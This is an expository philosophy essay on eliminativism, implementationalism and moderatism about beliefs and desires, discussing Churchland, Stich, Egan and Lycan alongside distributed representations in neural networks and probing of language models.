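# Do Beliefs and Desires Exist? Eliminativism, Implementationalism and Moderatism about Folk Psychological States

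## Three answers to the question whether beliefs exist

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states. For example, someone might say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical practices among those that seem to depend on such explanations. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether anything inside the woman corresponds to the words "believed" and "wanted". The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers can read and alter directly.

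The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the generalization behind such explanations. If someone desires X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. If X is staying dry and Y is taking the umbrella, the neighbour's remark follows, given a further belief he leaves unspoken, that umbrellas keep rain off. One exception is a woman who cares more about looking unbothered by the weather than about staying dry. She will leave the umbrella at home, and a neighbour who knows how strong her desires are will predict that too.

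Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states that take a stance towards a content. The content is what the state is about, and it can be stated in a "that" clause. The woman believes that it will rain, while a farmer may hope that it will and a bride may fear that it will, so one content can go with several attitudes. Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains by what it takes for each to succeed. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If the sky stays clear, the woman's belief was false. If she gets soaked anyway, her desire to stay dry is unsatisfied, but not false.

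A content needs a vehicle, which is the physical state or pattern that carries it. The sentence "it will rain" has the same content in ink as in chalk, though the vehicles are different. If the woman has a belief about the rain, its vehicle is presumably something in her brain, and much of the dispute is about what that vehicle would have to be like.

The word "because" in the neighbour's remark also matters, since it seems to pick out a cause. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of Alice, who goes to her office because she wants to send e-mail. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, and that desire might have taken her there on another day, but this time she goes because of the e-mail. In the first half of the twentieth century, philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Anscombe denied that reasons are causes. They held that a reason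 makes an action intelligible without causing it. If they were right, discoveries about brains could hardly threaten the neighbour's explanation. The causal reading has since become dominant, largely through the work of Donald Davidson, and on that reading evidence about what causes behaviour could count against folk psychology.

### The three positions

Eliminativism is the view that beliefs, desires and the like do not exist and will have no place in a mature science of the mind. An eliminativist can admit that the neighbour predicts the woman's behaviour rather well, but she denies that any state of the woman was the belief that it would rain, or had the effects that the neighbour ascribes to it. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they revised their idea of it drastically but did not conclude that there was no light. Scientists did conclude that there were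 no demons, because nothing in the modern account of mental disorder resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be called one. Eliminativists usually compare beliefs to demons, and expect science to reject beliefs for the same reason.

Some writers use "eliminativism" for a milder doctrine, on which beliefs and desires exist but the categories are useless to science, just as weeds exist but botanists have no use for the concept. Eliminativism proper denies that beliefs and desires exist.

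Implementationalism is the view that beliefs and desires exist and that identifiable structures in a brain or network implement them. One structure in the woman carries the content that it will rain, another implements her desire to stay dry, and together they cause her to reach for the umbrella. The best-known version is the language of thought, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. As Egan summarizes it, to believe that Clinton is a Democrat is to stand in a certain computational relation to an internal sentence that means that Clinton is a Democrat. The structure that carries the belief's content is then something like a stored formula.

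Moderatism is the position between these, and is less of a school than the other two. Moderatists hold that we should keep beliefs and desires as useful approximations to neural processes that do not match them exactly. On this view, the neighbour's explanation is roughly right. It captures a real regularity in what the woman does, but it will go wrong where the underlying processes depart from it. Newtonian mechanics is a useful approximation of this kind in physics, and Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, used that comparison to defend approximate theories of cognition, though he had theories about symbols in mind. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a similar view. Dennett treats talk of belief as a quick way to predict a system's behaviour, and thinks the patterns it captures are real in about the way that centres of gravity are.

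The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces eliminativism to the middle of the twentieth century. Wilfrid Sellars suggested in 1956 that people get their conception of the mind from an inherited theory, not from direct access to its workings, but he thought the theory was correct. W. V. O. Quine (1960) and Paul Feyerabend (1963) were more willing to abandon it. Quine asked why anyone should add mental states to bodily states that "exist anyway", and Feyerabend argued that practically any version of materialism would undermine the common-sense view of the mind. In 1965, Richard Rorty seemed to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are brain processes, and in 1972 William Lycan and George Pappas pointed out that these claims are inconsistent. Around 1980, eliminativists turned their attention from sensations to beliefs, most notably in Paul Churchland's 1981 article on the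 propositional attitudes and Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*.

### Neural networks and distributed representations

Since the late 1980s a good part of the argument has run through neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number, its activation. Connections join the units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. In Smolensky's description, the influence of one unit on another is the activation of the first times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit combines these influences by some simple formula, typically

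$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ is a fixed function. A user sets the activations of the input units, activity spreads along the connections, and an answer appears on the output units. Between input and output there are usually hidden units, which stand for neither.

A learning procedure can set the weights automatically. It takes sample pairs of inputs and correct outputs and adjusts the weights until the network gives roughly the right output for each input. This also determines what the hidden units do, although no one specifies their values. Large language models are very large networks of this general sort. The word "neural" is misleading, however. Smolensky thought it a mistake to read the models of his day as descriptions of neurons, and he placed them at a level somewhere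 above.

A network might therefore hold a content in its activations, which change from moment to moment, or in its weights, which persist. Egan suggests that the pattern of activation might account for occurrent beliefs, which are currently influencing a person's behaviour. She suggests that the weights and the history of learning might account for standing beliefs, which a person holds even when asleep, such as a belief about the capital of France.

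The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart 1986) describes the alternative, a distributed representation, in which many units carry each content and each unit helps to carry many contents. For example, a made-up network might have three input units and one output unit, where a positive output means "take the umbrella" and a negative output means "leave it". The pattern (1, 2, 2) over the input units represents that it will rain, and the pattern (2, 1, −2) represents that the car is at the door. The output is the weighted sum of the inputs, and the network should output +1 for rain and −1 for the car.

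Here is a rule that does the job. To store a response, multiply the pattern by the desired output, divide by 9 (the sum of the squares of the numbers in either pattern), and add the result to the weights. Starting from zero, rain contributes (1/9, 2/9, 2/9) and the car contributes (−2/9, −1/9, 2/9). The final weights are their sum, (−1/9, 1/9, 4/9). With these weights rain gives

$$\frac{(-1)(1)+(1)(2)+(4)(2)}{9}=1,$$

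and the car gives (−2 + 1 − 8)/9 = −1. Both responses are in there, and yet no weight belongs to either of them.

Subtracting what the car contributed changes all three weights, but the response to rain stays at exactly 1 while the response to the car drops to 0. A change to every weight has therefore removed one stored item and left the other alone. This works because the two patterns are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding units add up to 0. If the pattern for the car were instead (2, 1, 2), which is much like the pattern for rain, the same rule would produce the weights (−1/9, 1/9, 0) and outputs of 1/9 for rain and −1/9 for the car. Learning about the car would then have reduced the response to rain by eight ninths. The weights (−1, 1, 0) would serve both patterns, and a procedure that kept correcting its errors could reach them, but the single edit does not.

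Interference of this kind can be useful. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns prevent it entirely but also prevent generalization. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns, teaching it that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do. People reason like this too. The usefulness of such generalization is a reason to expect brains and networks to have overlapping representations, so that changes to one content will often affect others.

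"Distributed" also has a weaker sense. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates composition from superposition. Under composition, a network represents a green square by activating one unit for green and another for square, so the object is spread over two units but each unit has a plain meaning. Under superposition, unrelated contents share the same units, as rain and the car do above. Superposition makes it harder to find one belief in one place. The thesis *Distributed Representation* treats superposition as the essence of distribution.

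### Existence and architecture

*Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992) describes two debates that many writers have linked. One is about whether beliefs and desires exist. The other is about whether cognition is the manipulation of symbols, roughly as in a conventional computer program, or the spread of activation through units that are not symbols. Fodor used the plausibility of the symbolic picture to defend the reality of belief. Stich and others argued that if certain networks turned out to be the right models of the mind, this would support eliminativism.

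Their argument depends on propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and causal effects. They hold that folk psychology is committed to this claim, and that some distributed networks contain no separate part for any one proposition. They conclude that if human memory is like those networks, there are no beliefs. Egan agrees that folk psychology is committed to modularity but rejects the inference. She argues that folk psychology requires beliefs to be separate at its own level of description, which does not imply that they must be separate in the theory one level down. Her analogy is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical complex that realizes it has no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. The three-unit network illustrates the same point on a small scale, since it could lose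 one response and keep the other even though no weight was reserved for either.

Egan also notes that children ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions competently by the age of six or seven, and that nothing suggests they have any opinion about how a brain stores them. She concludes that folk psychology commits ordinary people to internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, but not to any view of how those states are built. This seems right, but a theory that implies so little about the brain is very hard to refute. Egan accepts that little short of a fantastical scenario would clearly falsify it.

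Bogdan (2015) goes further and holds that commonsense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early theory of how the mind works. If he is right, the assumption about architecture is false, and both the eliminativists and the defenders of belief who relied on it lose their argument.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if the mind manipulates symbols, those symbols might not sort into beliefs and desires. A pocket calculator manipulates symbols, for example, but people don't attribute beliefs to it. Stich argued in 1983 that even conventional computational psychology should not classify mental states as beliefs and desires.

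Recent evidence about language models needs the same care. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether the lists of numbers inside networks have a hidden symbolic structure. They built a formula that pairs each element of an input with its position, for instance "cats" with "subject", and fitted it to the network's internal representations. When they replaced those representations with the formula's output, the networks behaved much as before. They found such structure in all seven large language models they analysed. They could also edit the structure. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

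This is good evidence that networks can approximate symbol structures, but it doesn't settle whether the model believes anything about a doctor. A system can represent a sentence, with all its parts in order, without believing or disbelieving it.

The debate about beliefs and the debate about symbolic theories of cognition are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Smolensky, a co-author of McCoy's, sorted the positions of 1988 into eliminativist, implementationalist and "limitivist". He held the limitivist view, that networks realize symbol systems approximately and would match them exactly only in a limit. He applied all three terms to symbolic theories of cognition, so his rejection of eliminativism supports belief only with a further argument that beliefs stand to neural processes as symbols do. The relation between distributed representation and symbols is also disputed. *Why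 distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) contrasts those who regard distribution as one more way to implement symbols with those who see a fundamental difference.

### Four questions to ask of a finding

A system's architecture does not settle whether it has beliefs, so a finding has to be relevant to that question in some more specific way. Four questions illustrate this.

*Can an observer decode the content?* Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network has a feature for the property. Olah describes a network with a separate unit for every combination of shape and colour. A probe could detect red perfectly well by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, but the probe would be creating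 that category, because the network has no feature for red.

*Does the system use it?* A pattern might carry content without affecting anything that follows. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they change the internal state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The edit to the clever doctor was an example.

The test of propositional modularity is whether an experimenter can change one belief without changing others. In Egan's example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone. He may have forgotten nothing else, though Egan adds that he must also have forgotten that he unplugged something and that callers cannot reach him. A fair test should therefore expect beliefs that follow from one another to change together, and count only damage to unrelated beliefs against modularity.

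*Does it play the role of a belief?* A state can carry information that gets used without being a belief. A barometer carries information about coming rain, and an engineer can decode it and wire the barometer to a motor that opens an awning, but the barometer believes nothing. A belief combines with the person's desires and other beliefs. Because people want different things, the belief that it will rain may send one woman for her umbrella and another out to bring in the washing. Someone who believes that it will rain, and learns that rain will stop the match, will normally conclude that there will be no match.

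Behaviour that fits this role is strong evidence of beliefs and desires, but it can mislead. Egan imagines a robot that acts exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice remotely. We can use folk psychology to predict the robot's movements, but the beliefs and desires behind them belong to the Martians.

Typical versions of the three positions predict different answers.

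| Question | Eliminativism | Implementationalism | Moderatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an observer decode the content? | Sometimes, but the categories come from the observer | Yes, from an identifiable structure | Yes, with errors that vary by context |
| Does the system use it? | It uses information, in units that do not match beliefs | Yes, and the structure drives behaviour as the belief should | Largely, along with much that no belief describes |
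| Can an experimenter change it without changing others? | No | Yes, apart from contents that follow from it | In part, with leakage to similar contents |
| Does it play the role of a belief? | No | Yes | Well enough to predict behaviour within limits |

Successful decoding is compatible with all three positions, so probes alone cannot decide among them. Egan's view does not fit neatly into any of the three. She holds that beliefs exist and cause behaviour, and she would still hold this if nobody ever found a separate structure for any of them. Moderatism is hard to test because its defenders can always count a partial result in its favour. They have to specify in advance where the approximation should hold and where it should break down, as physicists can for Newtonian mechanics, or no evidence could count against their view.

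## The case for eliminating belief and desire

Most discussion of eliminativism starts from an argument by Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. It has five premises:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could turn out to be false.
2. It leaves much of mental life unexplained, including sleep, learning and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved in at least twenty-five centuries.
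4. Its categories do not fit in with the growing sciences, from chemistry through evolutionary biology to neuroscience.
5. When a theory has failings like these, later science will probably displace its posits and not reduce them.

A posit is something a theory introduces to explain observations. Scientists reduce a posit when they identify it with something in a newer theory, as physicists did with light, and displace it when they find nothing to identify it with. Churchland concludes that beliefs and desires are heading for displacement.

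He thinks that folk psychology is quite probably false, but he says the facts so far show only that its record makes it a serious candidate for elimination. The argument is a forecast about an unfinished science, so someone could accept the first four premises and still predict that folk psychology will survive.

### Testing the premises

Churchland's main reason for calling folk psychology a theory is that explanation and prediction need laws, however rough. If a neighbour can predict that the woman will take her umbrella, he must be relying on some general connection between what people believe and want and what they do. Churchland writes out several such laws and compares them with laws of physics. Here is one of each, in plain words:

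- If x has mass m and a net force f acts on it, then x accelerates at f/m.
- If x believes that p, and also that if p then q, then x will believe that q, unless x is confused, distracted or the like.

The physical law holds for any numbers m and f and uses an arithmetical relation between them, while the psychological law holds for any propositions p and q and uses a logical relation. Churchland thinks this parallel refutes some philosophers' view that the "that" clauses in belief reports set the mind apart from everything physical, since "has a mass of" takes a number in much the same way that "believes that" takes a proposition.

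This also gives Churchland an answer to the problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. Nobody can deduce another person's beliefs from her behaviour, and generalizing from one's own case means relying on a single example. Churchland instead treats the claim that other people have mental states as a hypothesis. It is credible as long as it explains their behaviour better than rival hypotheses do, so a better one could always replace it.

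Bogdan, as we saw, denies that folk psychology is a theory of how the mind works. Eliminativism could survive this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an eliminativist needs to claim only that the concept of belief includes some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs aren't part of any quasi-scientific theory either, and that is no reason to think they might exist. But Churchland's complaints about sleep and the lack of progress since antiquity are about how well a theory performs. If folk psychology isn't a theory, those complaints no longer help the eliminativist, who has to show directly that nothing in the head is enough like a belief.

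Churchland argues that folk psychology leaves much unexplained besides sleep and mental illness, including creative imagination, differences in intelligence, perceptual illusions, the speed of memory, and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. He is right about this, but as Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985, a theory can leave many things unexplained without being wrong about any of them. The neighbour who explains the woman's umbrella by a belief about rain makes no claim about why she sleeps. Churchland himself accepts that the failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false.

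Learning is a harder case, because Churchland thinks that folk psychology gives a bad account of it rather than none. If learning consists in storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, that account cannot explain how a creature learns to store and manipulate them. Infants and animals also learn a great deal without language. Fodor responds that the language-like medium of thought is innate, so nobody has to learn it. A simpler response is that ordinary people never held that all learning is of this kind. When they say that a child has learned to swim, they do not suppose that she did it by acquiring beliefs about water.

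Churchland argues that folk psychology has stagnated. He points out that people once explained the wind, the sea and the moon by anger, fury and jealousy, but now reserve such explanations for people and the higher animals, so the theory is no longer applied to most of what it once covered. He also says that even in the cases that remain, people explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did.

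Folk psychology's shrinking scope could just as well count in its favour. People tried explaining rivers by their moods, found that it didn't work, and stopped, as users of a good theory should. The lack of improvement is a fairer complaint, though defenders reply that folk psychology has prompted productive research in scientific psychology. People also have little reason to change a practice that already serves its purpose. Churchland accepts this defence only for perfect theories, which seems too strict.

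He has a related argument by induction. Folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be badly wrong, so folk psychology, which has a harder subject, probably is too. But the sample is biased, because people mostly call something a folk theory when science has replaced it. Everyday beliefs that survived, such as the belief that children tend to resemble their parents, rarely get the label.

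### Alchemy and functional states

Churchland thinks folk psychology's worst failing may be its poor fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience combine into one account of what a human being is and how the body moves, and that account does not include beliefs.

Functionalists have an explanation for why beliefs are missing from neuroscience. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role in relation to perception, behaviour and other mental states, no matter what it is made of. Beliefs would then be missing from neuroscience for the same reason that mousetraps are missing from metallurgy, which is that both are defined by what they do rather than by their material.

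Churchland answers with an example from alchemy. Some alchemists held that four spirits, mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, gave substances their properties, and that mercury made metals shine and melt easily. If alchemy had survived into the age of modern chemistry, a clever alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state, a disposition to reflect light, to liquefy when heated, and to combine with other matter in the same state. No discovery about atoms could have refuted him, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. Churchland says the same trick would save phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and the four humours of medieval medicine.

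The story shows that a functional definition alone is no defence against elimination. It does much less to show that folk psychology is like alchemy. By Churchland's own account, what control the alchemists had came mostly from craft skill, and their theory lagged behind their practice. If people's predictions of one another really depend on what they take each other to believe, then the comparison fails in the most important respect, because folk psychology guides those predictions in a way that the theory of the four spirits never guided the alchemists' work.

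The dispute is not really about neurons, either. Churchland adds that eliminativists can agree that the mind is an abstract functional organization, as long as they hold that the correct account of that organization will look nothing like folk psychology.

Stephen Stich, for some years a leading sympathizer with eliminativism, had another reason to think that belief and desire would fit poorly into scientific psychology and should be left out of it. As he later summarized his 1983 book, ascriptions of belief are vague and depend on the context and the observer, including how far the observer shares the believer's outlook. As with weeds, this supports at most the milder doctrine that belief and desire are not scientific categories, not the eliminativist claim that they don't exist.

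Churchland also sketches what might replace folk psychology. In one scenario, future neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the solids move and interact. A sentence that someone confidently asserts is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow. In a more speculative scenario, people link their brains with an artificial copy of the nerve fibres that join the two hemispheres. Churchland puts the capacity of the natural fibres at more than 200 million bits per second, compared with less than 500 for spoken English. People linked like this might give up language altogether, and propositional attitudes with it.

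Churchland presents the story about solids as a case of elimination, but this is doubtful. He grants that the projections carry significant information about the states behind them, and that everyday practice might go on as before. A moderatist would describe the same future by saying that belief reports are approximations to something richer. The imagined neuroscience is compatible with both descriptions. Which one is correct depends on how wrong a theory can be before its terms stop referring to anything, and Churchland's premises don't settle that.

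### A theory in the head or in the talk

Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, separate four claims that eliminativists tend to make together:

- Words like "belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory of the mind, which is folk psychology.
- This theory is seriously mistaken about the states and processes that produce behaviour.
- A mature science of the mind and brain will not refer to beliefs and desires.
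- Beliefs and desires do not exist.

The claim that beliefs and desires do not exist is by far the most drastic of these. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no beliefs or desires, both answers are wrong. Stich and Ravenscroft find it unclear how eliminativists reach this conclusion. Some seem to infer directly that beliefs do not exist because the theory is false. Others seem to use the prediction about science as an intermediate step, though they rarely spell out the argument.

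Stich and Ravenscroft are mainly interested in the claim that there is a theory at all. This claim is puzzling, since ordinary people do not think they are using a theory when they explain one another, and could not state it if asked.

They trace the idea partly to a story Sellars told in 1956. In the story, a community can talk only about public objects. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing, and he proposes that inner episodes, modelled on speech, cause what they do. He teaches the theory to the rest of the community. They apply it to others first, and then learn to report their own inner episodes without checking their behaviour. Nothing like this happened, but if it had, people would talk about their minds just as they do now, and their sincere reports could still be mistaken.

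The idea also comes from cognitive science. Cognitive scientists typically explain an ability by positing a body of information that the person uses, often without being aware of it. Fodor illustrated this with a little man in the head who ties shoes by looking up the instructions in a book called *Tying One's Shoes*. A full explanation would replace him with simpler and simpler assistants, until every remaining task was one the nervous system is wired to do directly. People could use a tacit theory of the mind in the same way, which would explain why they cannot state it.

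"Folk psychology" can therefore mean two things. On the internal reading, it is whatever body of information in people's heads enables them to describe, explain and predict one another. On the external reading, it is a theory implicit in their talk. This might be the platitudes that almost everyone accepts, or a tidier set of principles from which those platitudes follow. One of Stich and Ravenscroft's examples is that someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. People find this obvious, but it doesn't follow that any such principle is stored in their heads.

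An eliminativist needs a theory that makes claims, since only claims can be false, and the internal reading doesn't guarantee that there is one. The little man might have a book of statements about the mind and a second book of rules for using them, in which case the statements could be false. But he might have only the rules, which, like a recipe, can work well or badly but can't be false. Or the information might be stored in a network, with no single good way to translate it into sentences. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that eliminativists who adopt the internal reading are making a risky bet about how people understand one another.

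Eliminativists who assume that people predict behavior using a stored theory would be wrong if simulation theorists turned out to be right. On the simulation view, people imagine having another person's beliefs and desires, use their own decision-making to work out what they would do, and expect the other person to do the same. This requires no stored theory. In 1992 Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that this would ruin eliminativism, because a theory that does not exist cannot be false. Stich and Ravenscroft think this was too hasty, because people who simulate one another still accept platitudes about beliefs and desires, and those platitudes can be false.

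So the argument needs either the external reading or an internal theory that happens to consist of statements. But on the external reading, many equally simple theories might yield the same platitudes, so there may be no single theory to refute. The theory an eliminativist picks may also have little to do with how people actually understand each other.

This is a particular problem for Churchland. He calls the laws of folk psychology familiar homilies, which suggests the external reading, but also lore that people command tacitly, which suggests the internal one. If folk psychology is a set of homilies, its failure to progress since Sophocles shows little about any mechanism in the head. If it is the mechanism, nobody yet knows whether it contains any claims that could be false.

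### From a false theory to missing posits

If folk psychology, on the external reading, is seriously mistaken about beliefs, one can infer that beliefs are not as people think they are, but not that there are none. To infer that there are none, an eliminativist has to add a claim about what it takes for a word to refer. Stich says in *Do True Believers Exist?* that he came to see this gap as the weak point in the usual arguments, and that the problem grew as he tried to fix it.

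Pinder briefly defines the two main accounts of how terms refer to things. According to descriptivist theories, speakers associate a term with certain descriptions, and it refers to whatever satisfies them or comes close enough. According to causal-historical theories, a term refers to whatever somebody originally named with it, provided that later speakers got the word from earlier ones in an unbroken chain. On these causal-historical theories, speakers can be wrong about nearly everything to do with a thing and still refer to it.

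Atoms and phlogiston show how much depends on the choice. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton held that elements consist of indivisible atoms, that all atoms of an element have the same weight, and that atoms combine in fixed proportions to form compounds. Atoms in fact have parts, and atoms of the same element can differ in weight, but nobody infers from Dalton's errors that there are no atoms. Earlier chemists held that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it in burning. In fact burning things generally take up oxygen, and chemists now say that there is no phlogiston.

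A descriptivist can get both verdicts only by setting the right threshold for how much of a theory something must fit. If a term refers only to something that fits nearly all of the theory, Dalton's mistakes may mean that atoms don't exist either. Every current theory probably contains a few errors, so if small errors were enough to prevent reference, probably nothing that anyone now believes in would exist. Stich calls this extreme result "pan-eliminativism". If a looser fit is enough, atoms exist, and perhaps beliefs do too.

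Causal-historical theories have the opposite problem. They allow that Dalton referred to atoms despite his mistakes about them, but they may also imply that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about many of its properties. William Lycan inclined towards a causal-historical theory of "belief". He thought that the word points dimly at some natural kind that mature psychology will identify, and that this kind may have only a few of the properties that people ascribe to beliefs. On that view, it is hard to see what could show that there are no beliefs. It is also unclear when anyone is supposed to have named them, since Jones, who does so in Sellars's story, is fictional.

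The same neuroscientific findings could be compatible with either the existence or the nonexistence of beliefs, depending on what counts as a belief. Suppose that neuroscientists find states that carry contents, arise from perception and combine with desires to cause action, but that these states are not separate from one another and have no sentence-like structure. Stich, William Ramsey and Joseph Garon's argument about distributed networks concerns roughly this case. If separateness is like the indivisibility that Dalton attributed to atoms, then beliefs exist and people were wrong about them. If nothing could count as a belief without being separate, then there are no beliefs.

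Stich, like Ramsey and Garon, at first thought that the correct theory of reference must lie between Lycan's and the strict descriptivist one. By 1991 he thought there was no correct theory for cases like these. People disagree about how wrong a theory must be about something it posits before that thing counts as not existing, and their intuitions about imaginary cases conflict. He concluded that eliminativism is very likely neither true nor false, and that if it does have a definite truth value, it is probably uninteresting.

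There is a good reply to Stich's doubt. Most people are sure that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing, although they have no theory of reference, so failures of reference evidently occur. The doubt would also count against the realist, who says that "belief" does refer. But reference could have clear cases at both extremes and unclear ones in between, as baldness does. An eliminativist therefore has to show that beliefs are about as far from anything real as demons are. If folk psychology turns out to be partly right and partly wrong, Stich's doubt applies in full.

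### Prediction and rationality

The most common objection to eliminativism is that folk psychology works. Almost everyone predicts that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and she nearly always does. Patricia Kitcher, Fodor and others have argued that folk psychology succeeds because it is roughly true, and that beliefs really exist. Eliminativists reply that a familiar theory can look successful while being completely wrong, because its users overlook its failures. Churchland suspects that people get folk psychology to fit by choosing their cases and forcing their interpretations.

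This suspicion is plausible for explanations, because people give them after the event, when they can always find a belief or desire that fits. It is less plausible for predictions, because anyone can check them. A better reply is that many successful predictions don't depend on attributing beliefs. A cat can anticipate which way a mouse will run, and people who expect the motorist to stop may just know what motorists do. Another reply appeals to simulation. One person's decision-making may be a good guide to another's because the two work alike, even if both people describe the process badly.

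These replies are weakest where a prediction depends on the content of a particular belief. Suppose a woman writes to her brother in another country that she will take the 9.15 from Lyon on Thursday, and he knows that the 9.15 does not run on Thursdays. He can predict, days ahead, that she will be on the platform waiting for it. General knowledge of travellers would not single out that platform at that time. An eliminativist needs to explain why attributing this false belief to her gives the right prediction, and the neuroscience that is supposed to provide the explanation does not yet exist.

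Another objection is that folk psychology describes an ideal. To say what someone believes is partly to say what she ought to infer. People who fail to make those inferences don't refute folk psychology, just as bad players don't refute the rules of chess. Dennett has defended a similar view.

Churchland replies that a law is not normative just because it involves logical relations. The gas law relates temperature to pressure and volume by arithmetic, and nobody thinks that gases ought to obey it. People admire many, but not all, of the patterns that folk psychology describes. For example, someone who wants a thing with all her heart and learns that she will not get it is usually shattered, which is hardly an ideal. He adds that these laws involve only a thin kind of rationality, and that neuroscientists may eventually find better standards for thinking than any that apply to sentences.

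The comparison with gases is imperfect because people apply the laws of folk psychology differently. If a man says that it will rain and then leaves his umbrella behind, his neighbour does not treat him as a counterexample, but concludes that he was joking or doesn't mind getting wet. People choose which beliefs and desires to ascribe partly so that others make sense, whereas physicists have no such aim when they assign a temperature to a gas. This supports the objection, but it also weakens the argument from success, because the fit between mental states and behaviour is weaker evidence if people can always adjust the states to fit.

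### Introspection and common sense

Churchland rejects the common view that people can know they have beliefs just by noticing them, without a theory. He argues that introspective judgements are learned habits of applying concepts to one's own internal states, so they are only as good as those concepts. People in antiquity were just as certain that they could see the sphere of the heavens turning. Jones's compatriots would also have been sure of their inner episodes, but if his theory had been bad, all their reports could have been false.

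This shows that introspection could mislead people about beliefs, but not that it does. The ancients did see the stars change position, though they were wrong about what was moving. Similarly, a woman who notices that she expects rain is presumably noticing something, and whether it should be called a "belief" is again partly a question about reference.

Lycan thinks introspection could provide a powerful defence of belief, but his own argument does not use it. He borrows a strategy from G. E. Moore. When philosophers denied that material objects exist, Moore replied that he had hands. If an argument is valid, nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, but anyone can reject a premise instead. Lycan finds it more plausible that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa than that all the premises of an argument for eliminativism are true. He accepts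 that science can overturn common sense, but he thinks no scientific finding implies on its own that there are no beliefs. He thinks eliminativists always need a philosophical premise connecting the science to what exists, and that such a premise will always be less credible than the claim about Granny.

The obvious candidate for this premise is a claim about reference, and we have seen how shaky such claims are. But Lycan's argument seems to prove too much. He accepts that physicists have shown a granite boulder to be mostly empty space, and that one could fairly express this by saying the boulder is not solid. This conclusion also needs a connecting premise, that solid things are full of matter throughout. If such premises could never outweigh common sense, physicists could not have corrected the common-sense view that the boulder is solid.

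Lycan deals with the boulder by distinguishing two senses of "solid". The boulder is solid in the sense that it is hard and has no perceptible gaps, but not in the sense of being filled with matter throughout. He allows that science might force a similar distinction on "believe". People would then certainly have beliefs in a superficial sense but might lack them in a more demanding one. He thinks no eliminativist argument has yet shown even that this distinction is needed.

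### Self-refutation

Some critics say that eliminativists refute themselves by stating their view. C. D. Broad made a similar complaint as early as 1925. Churchland sets out the charge roughly as follows:

1. A statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief, and the speaker intends to communicate something by it.
2. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the statement of it is a meaningless string of noises.
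4. A meaningless string of noises is not true.
5. So eliminativism is not true.

A shorter version is that people can assert only what they believe, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one belief.

The sentence "there are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and it was presumably true before there were any animals. Critics object that asserting it is self-refuting, because they assume that meaning or assertion requires belief. But this assumption is part of the folk psychology in dispute. Eliminativists think that something other than belief underlies meaningful speech, so a critic who insists that only belief could do so has assumed that they are wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that the objection begs the question.

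Churchland illustrates this with a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people held that a substance called vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones. One of them might have argued that a person who denies vital spirit must, if he is right, have none himself, and that he must therefore be dead and his words meaningless noise. Lycan, who rejects eliminativism, also considers the self-refutation charge hopeless.

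Paul Boghossian's version of the charge that eliminativism is incoherent is harder to dismiss. He argues that the reasons for denying content to mental states apply just as well to sentences. If no sentence has truth conditions, "people have beliefs" cannot be false, but eliminativists say it is. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that he assumes a truth-conditional theory of meaning, which many eliminativists would reject. Eliminativists would then need a different account of language, which Devitt and Rey think makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

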